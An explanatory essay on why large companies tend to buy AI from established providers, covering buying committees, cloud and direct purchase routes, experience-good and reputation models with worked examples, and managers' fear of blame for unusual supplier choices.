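# Why enterprise buyers favour established AI providers

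## How companies buy AI, and what makes a provider established

Enterprise AI procurement is how large companies and public bodies choose, check and contract for artificial intelligence systems. These buyers differ from consumers mainly because several people must agree to a purchase, and most of those people will never use the product. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, enterprise buyers have had a wide choice of suppliers. Some are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others are older software and cloud firms, above all Microsoft, that added AI to their existing products. There are also many start-ups. Large buyers often say they prefer a supplier they know. That preference alone does not show that the first company in the market will keep its lead, though observers often conclude that it will.

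### From request to signature

Claims handlers at a hypothetical insurer want an AI model to summarise case files. The insurer would follow a common route to buying one.

The request usually comes from people who have already tried such a tool, often on a private account. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's Project NANDA, reported regular personal use at more than 90% of the companies surveyed, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The exact gap deserves little weight because the sample was small, with interviews at 52 organisations and 153 survey answers collected at conferences. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which surveys 100 technology executives every year, found a similar pattern. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the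 survey's second-to-last round, reported that many chief information officers (CIOs) bought the business version of ChatGPT because their staff loved it: "It's the brand name they know."

Next, the claims department needs money. Innovation funds, where a failed experiment matters little, provided a quarter of company spending on language models in 2024. Wang and colleagues found that the funds' share had dropped to 7% a year later. The rest came from the ordinary budgets of IT and the business units, so the claims tool now competes with everything else the department might buy.

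Specialists then join the purchase. A security officer assesses the risk, lawyers read the data obligations, finance staff question the cost and procurement staff negotiate the terms. According to the trade site EM360Tech, each of them defines value differently. The supplier must also pass a formal vendor check during this stage. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, which draws on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, reports that 13 people inside the company and nine outside it influence the average purchase. When the product includes generative AI, the core buying group doubles from seven members to 14. Procurement staff act as decision-makers 53% of the time, though many sellers still think of them as price negotiators. Large groups are slow, but they are partly a way of spreading responsibility, and Forrester reported that 94% of buyers in groups of six or more saw benefits,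 including a better chance of securing the budget and getting approval.

The insurer will probably pay for a trial. More than 60% of the buyers in Forrester's survey had bought a trial in some form, but only just over a third planned to move to the full version with the same provider. Challapally and colleagues report that firms with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full use, while the fastest mid-sized firms took 90 days.

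An executive, often the CIO, gives final approval, sponsors the project and answers for it afterwards. Some purchases start with the board. The research firm Gartner (2026) reports that 68% of technology buying teams suffer unhealthy conflict, and its analyst Kevin Lindsay says the most urgent cause is reactive purchases outside the planning cycle, "often at the urging of a board or CEO". Teams in such conflict are seven times more likely to regret what they bought. The board may also ask a year later why the company chose this supplier, and the person who knows may have moved on by then. In 49% of the projects with unhealthy conflict, the leadership of the buying team had changed.

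So people who have never summarised a claims file decide which tool will do it. They find it easier to compare providers' names, track records, balance sheets and existing contracts than to compare the summaries, and this gives established providers an advantage.

### Three ways to buy the same model

The insurer must also decide what to buy. It can contract directly with a frontier lab, in which case its own engineers write software that sends case files to the model, and the insurer pays by volume. Usage-based sales of this general kind supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

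The insurer can instead get the same model through a cloud company that already hosts its computing. Large cloud customers often commit to a minimum spend over several years, and spending on the model can count towards it. Amazon (2026) sells OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service at OpenAI's own prices, and the usage counts towards existing commitments. Microsoft does much the same with Anthropic's Claude models, which appear as a single line on the customer's Azure bill. Microsoft argues that most company AI projects stall on procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom on model quality. OpenAI makes a similar case for its own sales through Amazon. Both companies profit from this route, so their claims about how much it helps are weak evidence, but it does let the insurer's procurement team use a contract it has already negotiated.

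The legal arrangements are less simple than the billing, because the data processor, the firm that handles customer data on the customer's behalf, depends on the platform. On Bedrock, it is Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. On Microsoft's platform, Anthropic runs Claude and is the data processor. An insurer that chooses Microsoft's platform because it trusts Microsoft will still have to satisfy its lawyers about Anthropic handling its data.

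The third option is a finished application, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in Microsoft's office software) or a start-up's specialised claims tool. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that applications accounted for more than half of company spending on AI in 2025. The seller of an application often builds it on another firm's model. One purchase can therefore involve a start-up's product, a lab's model and a cloud company's contract, and "the provider" may mean any of those three companies.

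### Four meanings of "established"

People call a supplier established for at least four reasons. It may have been the first to sell in its category (the first mover), it may be well known, it may be financially solid enough that the buyer expects it to exist in five years, or it may already have a contract with that buyer (the incumbent supplier). Which firms count as established depends on the criterion used.

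| Provider | First in the market | Well known | Financially solid | Already under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in general-purpose chatbots | Yes, through ChatGPT | Large revenue, heavy cash burn | Rarely in 2022, commonly by 2026 |
| Microsoft | Early in coding assistants only | Yes, though Copilot less so | Yes | Very widely |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | Often, through cloud and office software |
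| Anthropic | No | Mostly among technical buyers | Improving, with very large commitments | Increasingly, often through a cloud company |
| New start-up | Possibly, in a narrow category | No | No | No |

The first column depends on how one defines the category. A first mover is the first company to sell, which rules out Google, although its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Microsoft was the early seller of coding assistants. Its GitHub Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model, went on sale some months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI was the first mover in general-purpose chatbots, and this abruptly raised its standing. According to CIO Dive, ChatGPT first brought the company to CIOs' attention, and two years later it was among the most popular business technology providers.

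Public awareness is easier to measure. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries and found that between 68% (Argentina) and 79% (Denmark) of people had heard of ChatGPT. Awareness of Google's Gemini was 59% in the United States but only 36% in Denmark. Awareness of Microsoft's Copilot was around 45% in Britain and the United States and below 30% in France, Japan and Argentina. These figures measure how well the public knows product names, and procurement officers will know Microsoft even if they haven't heard of Copilot.

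Microsoft and Google can fund AI from large businesses that have long been profitable. The finances of the two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are harder to judge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). However, Franzen points to a single equipment lease that commits the company to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, while much of its revenue is not backed by long-term customer commitments. OpenAI looked weaker in the spring.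 The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* put its expected cash burn at $25 billion against revenue of $30 billion, amid reports that it had missed revenue and user targets. On these figures, OpenAI ranks last of the four large companies on financial strength, although it leads on the first two tests.

The last column varies by customer and year. In 2022 many insurers had a contract with Microsoft, but hardly any had one with OpenAI. Google's models gained ground in large companies partly because those companies often had existing relationships with Google Cloud, as Wang and colleagues noted in 2025. The labs have since become incumbent suppliers themselves. Anthropic counted more than 1,900 customers that each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. But nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which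 all compete with it. When a customer buys this way, the cloud company may have a stronger claim than Anthropic to be the incumbent.

A start-up can be the first to sell a product of its kind and still fail the other three tests. Procurement leaders told Challapally and colleagues that they ignore most start-up pitches, however inventive the product. One buyer preferred to "wait for our existing partner to add AI".

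### What buyers say they prefer

The most quoted number on this subject comes from an a16z survey published in January 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). In it, 65% of executives said they preferred incumbent solutions when available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. The survey covered 100 executives at the level of vice-president or above, all at companies that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and were in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public firms.

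The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. An outside firm picked the executives from its own database, and all of them worked at companies already deploying AI. a16z warns that the sample may over-represent advanced adopters. a16z also invests in OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about its finding that OpenAI leads the market. Its investments are less of a reason to doubt the 65%, since a16z makes its money by funding start-ups and gains little from reporting that customers would rather avoid them.

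The more important question is what the executives meant by "incumbent". The figure appears in a passage about applications, where the leading incumbent is Microsoft, and two of the three reasons (integration and easy procurement) apply most strongly to a supplier already under contract. The figure is therefore evidence that buyers favour providers that are "established" in the fourth sense, not that they favour whoever came first.

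It is also a stated preference. An executive can agree with it without acting on it, and the words "when available" leave open what happens when the incumbent's product is missing or poor. Behaviour in the same survey is mixed. Microsoft 365 Copilot leads in workplace chat, but 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models, which a company strictly loyal to one supplier would not do. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from the labs, up from about 40% in March 2024. In the previous survey, software developers rated Microsoft's Copilot 48 points lower on a standard scale of customer recommendation after trying Cursor, a coding tool from an AI-native company (one founded to sell AI). Respondents who preferred AI-native suppliers in 2025 gave faster innovation as their main reason.

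### The argument for a first-mover advantage

The case that caution among buyers protects the first company in a market has four premises:

1. Buyers cannot fully check the quality of an AI product in advance.
2. When a purchase fails, colleagues and superiors blame the person who chose it more if the choice was unusual.
3. Approvers and formal checks accept a known name or a track record as a reason to buy.
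4. The first mover gains reputation and customers before its rivals, and keeps them.

Therefore first movers win enterprise contracts.

The first premise, which has decent support, makes AI an experience good, a product whose quality the buyer learns only by using it. Wang and colleagues remark in the 2026 survey that companies do not know what "good" looks like until they try it. Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI*, surveyed 123 senior operators, a third of whom said their main obstacle was that they lacked the capacity to research and test new tools. Roughly 70% did not measure the effect of the AI they already had, so even using it may not show them how good it is. However, paid trials let buyers judge some of a product's quality before they commit to it, so the word "fully" in the premise matters.

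If premises 1 to 3 all hold, the insurer's safest choice in early 2023 would have been a company whose name the board recognised, whose accounts didn't worry the finance department, and whose contract the lawyers had already approved. Microsoft met these conditions, while OpenAI had sold the first product of the kind but was a company few insurers had ever dealt with. The three premises favour known suppliers, regardless of when they entered the market.

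Only premise 4 turns this into an advantage for the first mover, and it combines two claims, either of which could fail on its own. The first is that the first mover gains the reputation and the customers. OpenAI gained the reputation quickly, but some of the customer relationships its products earned went to Microsoft, an older firm. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) recounts that Microsoft held exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's products for three years, so Amazon's cloud customers who wanted them took their business to Microsoft. The second claim is that the first mover keeps what it gained. Wang and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that many of OpenAI's customers stay on older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough", and that switching costs (what a customer must spend or lose to change supplier) are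 rising.

Premise 4 also requires the first mover to become better known, or more deeply installed, than firms that buyers had trusted for decades before the new product existed, and to do so before those firms release their own versions. The premise's defenders tend to leave this comparison out.

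## Relying on a brand's reputation when quality is hard to check

The argument for a first-mover advantage assumes that buyers can't fully test an AI product before paying for it. If they could, the supplier's name would matter little to them. The strength of the argument depends on what buyers can't check and how long they remain unable to check it.

### What brand trust is

Brand trust is a buyer's belief, based on a supplier's name and record, that the supplier will deliver what it promises. A manager at the insurer relies on it when approving a product that nobody there has used, based on the supplier's record elsewhere. Brand trust is easy to confuse with other reasons for buying the same product, such as awareness, satisfaction and habit. A board member who has heard of ChatGPT is aware of the brand, but may know it from a news story about its mistakes. A claims handler who has used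 a tool for a year and likes it is satisfied with it, and no longer needs the supplier's name as evidence. If the insurer then renews the contract because nobody reconsidered it, it is acting out of habit.

Surveys seldom separate trust in a brand from habit or satisfaction with its products. The executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues gave trust as a reason for preferring incumbents, but many of them were presumably already using Microsoft's products, so their "trust" may include a good deal of satisfaction and habit. The difference matters to a rival because a better product can overcome satisfaction with the old one as soon as buyers try it, but brand trust can keep them from trying it.

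### Why buyers stay with the first product that worked

In 1970, Phillip Nelson introduced the idea of experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge only by using them. In *Product differentiation advantages of pioneering brands*, Schmalensee (1982) showed how the first seller of such a good can keep an advantage over later ones even when buyers are perfectly rational. Buyers try the first product because nothing else does the job, and if it works, they know what to expect from it. A later product may be just as good, but it may also fail, so its seller has to compensate buyers for the risk of trying it, usually with a lower price. Carpenter and Nakamoto (1989) point out in *Consumer Preference Formation and Pioneering Advantage* that in this model the first seller keeps its high share only as long as few buyers try the alternatives.

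Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that a known product is worth 100 a year to the buyer and costs 60, and that the buyer needs it for five years. A rival product has a 0.8 probability of being equally good and is otherwise worthless. The buyer needs a year to find out which, is indifferent to risk, and values money next year the same as money now.

- Staying with the known product gives the buyer a gain of 40 a year, or 200 in total.
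- If the buyer switches to the rival at price p and it works, the gain is 5 × (100 − p).
- If the rival fails, the buyer has paid p for nothing and goes back to the known product for four years, which gives 160 − p.

The expected gain from trying the rival is 0.8 × 5 × (100 − p) + 0.2 × (160 − p), or 432 − 4.2p. This reaches 200 when p is about 55.2. So the rival must charge 8% less than the known product to get a trial, although it is just as good if it works.

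The first product was once equally uncertain, but it didn't have to offer this discount. If it also had a 0.8 chance of working and the buyer had no alternative, the buyer would have tried it at any price up to about 95. The second product needs the discount because it arrived later, since both products have the same quality and the same chance of failing.

Now suppose that the buyer can tell after one month whether the rival works. A failure then wastes a twelfth of a year's price and value, and the rival can charge about 59.6. In general, the discount it must offer is

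(1 − q) × V × t ÷ (q × T + (1 − q) × t),

where q is the probability that the rival works, V is the yearly value of a working product, t is the length of the trial in years and T is the number of years the buyer needs the product. The top line is the value that the buyer expects to lose in a failed trial. The bottom line is the number of years for which the buyer expects to pay the rival's price. The highest prices at which the buyer would try the rival are as follows.

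| Chance that the rival works | One-year trial | Three-month trial | One-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57.8 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| 80% | 55.2 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 55.2 | 58.4 |

Short trials remove most of an established provider's advantage. If buyers think a rival's product has an 80% chance of working, shortening the trial from a year to a month cuts the discount the rival must offer by more than 90%. Even if they put the chance at 50%, the rival can get a one-month trial with a discount of under 3%.

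A short trial can still be expensive. If the security review and staff time cost the buyer 10 regardless of the result, the rival in the 80% case can charge only about 57.1 for a one-month trial. In a large company, these fixed costs may well matter more than the risk that the product disappoints.

In this model, the advantage belongs to the seller of the first product that worked for a particular buyer, even if that seller was not the first in the market. An insurer that first got useful summaries from an AI model inside Microsoft's software will treat OpenAI's own product as the newcomer whose quality is uncertain. Companies that already use or test several families of models, as most in the a16z survey did, have already put several products through this kind of trial.

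### What a trial leaves uncertain

The example assumes that a trial gives a clear answer, but real trials of AI products often don't, partly because the buyer may not know how to interpret the result. Most companies in Yen's survey didn't measure the effect of the AI they already had, and companies like these would learn little from a month with a new tool.

Sellers also influence what buyers learn. In *Demonstrations and Price Competition in New Product Release* (2018), the firm chooses how informative its demonstration is. The paper gives the examples of car dealers who pick the test-drive route and software firms that offer trial versions with limited features. An AI supplier that runs its demonstration on tidy sample documents makes the same kind of choice. The insurer would learn more from a demonstration that used the worst of its own case files.

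Carpenter and Nakamoto describe another obstacle, which would remain even if trials were free. When a kind of product is new, buyers don't know which features matter, and they learn this from the first good example they use. Vaseline came out in 1880 as a translucent, highly pure jelly, and buyers concluded that a good petroleum jelly should be translucent. Carpenter and Nakamoto tested the idea by creating markets for two unfamiliar kinds of product and varying the order in which different groups encountered the brands. People's preferences shifted towards the brand that entered first.

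This could happen with AI, since someone who learned to use chatbots with ChatGPT may judge later ones by how much they resemble it. But Carpenter and Nakamoto limit the claim to products whose ideal features are ambiguous and whose prices differ little in absolute terms, and they say later entrants may overcome the effect in personal computers. Enterprise AI largely meets the first condition, though for some tasks, such as writing code that passes a test, a company can measure what it wants. It meets the second less well because price differences can be large.

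Experience with one product can also help its rivals. In the markets that Chen models, a buyer who tries one product also learns something about the other. A company that has seen one language model summarise claims files correctly has good reason to think it more likely that another can too. In the table above, such a company would move from the bottom row towards the top.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect in a trial. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each month of leaking confidential files. A one-month trial will miss the problem 99% of the time, and a full year of use will miss it almost 89% of the time. So the insurer can test how good the summaries are, but it needs some other reason to trust the product's security and reliability under unusual conditions.

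### Reputation as a bond

One such reason is that the supplier would lose money by performing badly. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of that loss is enough to guarantee quality. They assumed that no court enforces the contract and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers can't see quality before they pay, but if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none buys from it again.

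Even this harsh punishment fails if competition has pushed the price down to cost. The firm then makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave and gains by delivering poor quality once at the full price. Customers must pay enough above cost for the firm's future profits to exceed what it could gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to protection money.

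Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, restate the condition in a simple form. Let H be the cost of good quality per period, L the cost of poor quality, P the price and r the interest rate. An honest firm earns P − H in every period, which is worth (P − H) ÷ r today. A cheating firm earns P − L once, which is worth (P − L) ÷ (1 + r). The two are equal when

P = H + r × (H − L).

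Suppose an AI supplier spends 50 a year to serve a customer properly, but could reduce this to 30 by quietly using a cheaper model and cutting support. At an interest rate of 10%, it has a reason to stay honest only if it charges at least 52, a margin of 2. The required margin varies considerably with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Yearly margin needed |
|---|---|
| Customers discover poor quality after one month | 0.2 |
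| After one year | 2 |
| After three years | 6.6 |
| After one year, and the supplier's sales grow by 5% a year | 1 |
| After one year, and the supplier has a 20% chance of closing each year | 7.5 |

The first three rows work against AI buyers who don't measure results, because a supplier can cheat them for longer. They also suggest that flexible contracts are a partial remedy. A customer who pays by volume and can leave next month puts more pressure on a supplier to keep quality up than one who has signed for three years, and so has less need of a trusted name.

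The last two rows, neither of which depends on who sold first, affect which suppliers deserve trust. Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller margin, because it has more future sales to lose relative to its current sales. That favours young AI companies. The risk of closure counts against them, and its effect is larger in this example. A firm that may not exist in two years has few future sales to lose, so a supplier's financial strength is evidence of how it will behave as well as whether it will survive.

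A firm has more to lose by cheating its customers if it can't recover what it spent on its brand. An expensive sign with the company's name on it, for example, loses its value if the company's reputation collapses. Klein and Leffler liken such spending to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Advertising can therefore reassure buyers even when it contains no information about the product. Equipment and long leases can serve the same purpose when the firm can't easily resell them. Anthropic's very large equipment lease gives it a strong reason to keep its customers, though it could also make a downturn harder to survive. The lease gives buyers less assurance if Anthropic could let other firms use the equipment.

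Some laboratory evidence suggests that pressure on prices weakens the mechanism. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* (2016) reports an experiment in which buyers' focus on price drove prices down to the competitive level, and quality was lower than when the experimenters fixed prices. A procurement department that bargains away a supplier's entire margin may therefore be weakening its assurance of quality.

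Rasmusen and Perri give some reason to think that relying on reputation favours the first mover. In their version of the model, the firms that buyers expect to deliver good quality do so, because they have profits to protect. A newcomer that buyers distrust can't win them over by charging less, even if it could produce good quality more cheaply. The model doesn't determine which firms buyers come to trust. If buyers trust whoever has performed well before, firms will compete to build a record early, and those that succeed will be hard to displace.

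Many firms had built a reputation before the AI market existed. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, shows that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. It may even take a market from the firms already there, because it can credibly promise high quality at a lower price. Microsoft is not a strict monopolist in office software, but it is much closer to being one than any AI lab is in models. If Copilot badly let customers down, Microsoft could lose some of its other sales, a risk that a company selling only AI does not face.

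### When industrial buyers rely on brands

These models assume a single rational buyer, but companies buy in groups that include specialists who are supposed to compare products on their merits. Researchers have long asked whether a supplier's name matters to such groups at all. An early example is *Industrial purchasing behavior* (Levitt, 1965), a Harvard study of how communications affect industrial buyers.

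*When do B2B brands influence the decision making of organizational buyers?* (Brown, Zablah and colleagues, 2011) found that companies rely on brands most when the risk of a purchase is either low or high, and least when it is in between. The paper drew on one study in which 206 members of buying groups responded to purchasing scenarios, and a survey of another 180. Its findings partly support two opposing views. The older view is that companies pay less attention to brands as a purchase becomes riskier, because they study the alternatives more carefully. The other is that companies rely on brands more when the stakes are high, because a brand reduces risk.

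One plausible explanation is that buyers choose a familiar name to save effort in routine purchases, compare suppliers carefully as the stakes rise, and return to familiar names when the stakes are so high that comparison no longer reassures them. The insurer's AI purchase is probably near the high end, since it involves confidential data and an unfamiliar technology. Brown and colleagues also found that the U-shape was more pronounced where suppliers competed less intensely. Competition in AI is fierce, so risk may affect reliance on brands less than it would in a less competitive market.

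Two related findings suggest that AI buyers rely on brands more than most buyers do. Brown (2007), in *Determinants of Brand Sensitivity in Organizational Buying Contexts*, concluded that the intangibility of a product was the main influence on how much a company relied on brands, and language models are highly intangible. Forrester's *Is Branding a Smart Investment for Your Organization?*, which discusses a later paper by Brown and co-authors, adds that buyers with too much information to process rely on cues such as brands. This research concerns industrial purchasing in general, and most of it predates generative AI by more than a decade.

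### How AI buyers respond to claims they can't check

*Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 450 senior technology decision-makers in Britain, the United States, France and Germany. Of these, 78% said that many AI companies make claims that are difficult to verify or compare, and 61% were unsure which products were credible because there were so many. This is decent evidence that buyers struggle to judge quality before they buy.

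Among respondents, 37% said their organisation favours larger or more established suppliers when claims are hard to verify, but more (46%) said the decision takes longer. Extra procurement or compliance checks were reported by 32%, while 27% said purchases are delayed and 16% said the company abandons the deal, in which case no supplier gains.

The Hoffman Agency, which published the survey, is a communications firm that works for technology companies and has an interest in the conclusion that suppliers need to present themselves more credibly. "Larger or more established" also combines size with familiarity, and neither implies that the supplier was first. When asked what raises their confidence in a supplier, 46% of respondents chose transparent explanations of how the product works, 41% chose case studies with measurable results and 40% chose proof of use at scale. A start-up can explain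 its product as well as anyone, but it will find proof of use at scale much harder to supply because it needs large customers first.

Buyers can think less of a trusted brand once they try an alternative. The most striking evidence is that software developers' net promoter score for Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor. This score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unhappy with it, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a 48-point fall is very large. Copilot need not have got any worse, because the developers' earlier satisfaction depended partly on having nothing to compare it with.

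Wang and colleagues don't say how many developers took part, and a16z invests in start-ups, so the exact size of the drop should be treated with some caution. But Schmalensee's model would predict a drop when the rival is easy to try and works. A developer can install a coding tool in minutes and judge it the same day, while a claims department needs months to learn whether its summaries caused errors.

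Even so, the 2026 survey found that GitHub Copilot was still the leading coding tool in large companies. The developers who changed their minds did not necessarily sign the contract, so Copilot's position must rest on more than its users' belief in its quality. Easier procurement and integration are likely reasons, along with the fear of blame for an unusual choice.

### Whether a reputation for safety sells

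Safety is a good test of brand trust because serious failures are rare, so customers have to rely heavily on the supplier's reputation. Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with AI safety, and its executives say that this helps it sell to businesses. The best support for that claim in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) comes from Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce. He says Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure than its competitors.

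These are the industries where one would expect a reputation for safety to matter most, and the pressure came from customers, not Anthropic's sales staff. Still, this is one account from a commercial partner. The customers may also have been responding to more than reputation, since Kahn notes that their impression was supported by independent public benchmarks, which let buyers check quality indirectly.

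In Kahn's other examples, companies chose Claude for its performance. The design software company Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a tool that turns instructions into working apps because Claude's code was better. The drug maker Novo Nordisk compared a range of models before building a system around Claude that cut the time needed to compile clinical trial reports from 12–15 weeks to 10–15 minutes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude for some work in Excel and PowerPoint after finding it better at those tasks. Kahn concludes that Claude has been winning business customers largely because it does these kinds of tasks better than its rivals, even though OpenAI is the better-known brand. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped it get onto shortlists in regulated industries, but these three companies made their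 choice by comparing products.

If a reputation for safety wins customers, a security failure should lose some. Klein and Leffler's account of reputation as a bond depends on this. Total revenue doesn't show whether the incidents that AI providers disclosed in 2026 had this effect, because a provider in a fast-growing market can lose customers and still grow. Better evidence would be a fall in renewals after a disclosure, or customers citing the incident as their reason for leaving. The effect could also be weak for reasons unrelated to trust, since customers have less reason to leave if the alternatives have had similar problems. A provider that reports its failures openly may also look worse than one that keeps quiet.

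Anthropic treats damage to its reputation as a commercial risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's share prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. According to the prospectus, customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection, however the court case ends. The dispute concerns politics and the terms of use more than any failure of the product. The passage also records no lost sales, and companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can foresee.

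## Why the person who signs avoids an unusual supplier

A buyer can believe that a start-up has the best product and still sign with someone else. If an insurer buys a claims tool that fails, the company loses money, and the executive who approved it may lose a promotion or a job. The second premise of the argument for a first-mover advantage is that the executive will get more of the blame if the choice was unusual.

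### The company's risk and the manager's risk

Companies can have good reasons to be cautious. An insurer that couldn't survive a botched claims system should accept a smaller expected gain for a lower chance of failure. A manager who fears blame, by contrast, is protecting their own position. A defensive choice is one made to protect the decision-maker, even though another option is better for the organisation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, add that the decision-maker must believe the other option is best. By that definition, an executive who buys from Microsoft because she thinks its product is best isn't choosing defensively, even if she is mistaken.

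An invented example shows how far the two kinds of caution can differ. A start-up's product has a 70% chance of gaining the company 10 million and a 30% chance of losing it 4 million, an expected gain of 5.8 million. A known supplier's product has an 80% chance of gaining it 6 million and a 20% chance of losing it 4 million, an expected gain of 4.0 million. The company should choose the start-up unless it gives losses at least 5.5 times as much weight as gains of the same size.

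The manager's expected score depends on how superiors hand out credit and blame.

| Credit and blame | Start-up | Known supplier | Manager picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for any success, −1 for failure with the known supplier, −5 for failure with the start-up | −0.8 | 0.6 | Known supplier |
| +1 for any success, −1 for any failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | Known supplier |
| Credit in proportion to the gain, −1 for any failure | 0.87 | 0.6 | Start-up |
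| Credit in proportion to the gain, −1 or −5 for failure as in the first row | −0.33 | 0.6 | Known supplier |

Equal blame alone doesn't change the manager's choice, because the known supplier succeeds more often and a large success earns no more credit than a small one. If credit is proportional, a gain of 6 million earns one point and a gain of 10 million earns 1.67. That alone doesn't change the choice either if failure with the start-up still brings five times as much blame as failure with the known supplier. With proportional credit, the manager picks the start-up only if that ratio is below about 1.9.

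In this example, the known supplier is the worse choice for the company even though it fails less often. The common defence of cautious managers, that known suppliers are safer, is therefore true here but doesn't justify the choice. The start-up is better for the company whenever its chance of success is above 57%, but the manager in the first row won't pick it unless that chance is above 93%. Below 57%, fear of blame does no harm, because the company should choose the known supplier anyway. An outsider who sees only the signed contract can't tell these cases apart. The 65% of executives who told a16z that they preferred incumbents may therefore include many who were right about what suited their company.

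### The saying about IBM

The best-known version of this idea is the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Its origin is uncertain. *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold*, Barry Popik's collection of dated uses, lists its earliest printed example from a 1978 issue of the magazine *Mini-Micro Systems*, which already treated the saying as conventional wisdom. In 1985 the *Dallas Morning News* called it a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s, but Popik lists no printed example from then.

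Accounts also differ on who said that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. The Dallas newspaper called it a favourite of business purchasers, while The Jakarta Post's *Nobody ever got fired for buying from IBM* (2017) attributes it to computer salespeople. IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM* repeats an allegation that IBM's own salesmen used it on customers who were considering a competitor. The source matters because a purchaser may be describing what happens at work, while a salesman may be trying to frighten a customer.

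Gene Amdahl, who left IBM to found a rival computer maker, said in 1975 that IBM's salespeople instilled "fear, uncertainty and doubt" in customers who were considering Amdahl products. The phrase is older, with examples from the 1920s. Amdahl had an obvious interest in making the accusation, and it does not show how often companies fired anyone for buying the wrong computer.

The supplier named in the saying has changed over time. By 1995 the trade magazine *Datamation* was applying it to Microsoft. A contributor to a database newsgroup in 1999 remembered Unix, Oracle and Windows NT each replacing IBM as the safe choice, and asked what would come next. So choosing the conventional supplier of the time protects the buyer, even if that supplier is not the oldest or the first. IBM entered the computer industry later than other big companies, according to The Jakarta Post. OpenAI may also have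 gone from unusual to conventional as executives grew more comfortable buying directly from the labs.

### Why it is safer to fail in company

Fear of an unusual failure can be rational even when employers judge their managers fairly. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputation in the job market may copy other managers and ignore what they know themselves. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make the same investment. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, set out its main assumptions:

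- Each manager has either high or low ability, and neither the manager nor the employer knows which.
- Able managers receive useful evidence about the investment. The others receive noise, which looks just the same to them.
- Two able managers receive the same evidence, so they make the same mistakes. Managers of low ability make mistakes independently.
- Employers see both decisions and the result, and pay managers according to how able they then appear.

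The third assumption makes it safer to fail alongside others than alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all managers are able, and that an able manager's evidence is right 70% of the time while other managers' evidence is right half the time. If employers expect both managers to follow their own evidence, they will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows.

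| | Second manager was right | Second manager was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first manager | 64% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the first manager | 47% | 20% |

A manager who fails alone looks much worse than one who fails with a colleague, because two able managers could easily have made the same mistake. Even succeeding alone looks slightly worse than failing together, because the disagreement suggests that at least one of the two had no useful evidence. Succeeding alone would look better than failing together if the evidence were good enough for able managers to be right more than 75% of the time.

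Now suppose that the second manager's evidence contradicts the first manager's decision. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both choices are equally likely to be right. The second manager would get an average rating of 33% by following their own evidence and 58% by copying, so they copy. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog", because employers who understand this learn nothing about the second manager's ability.

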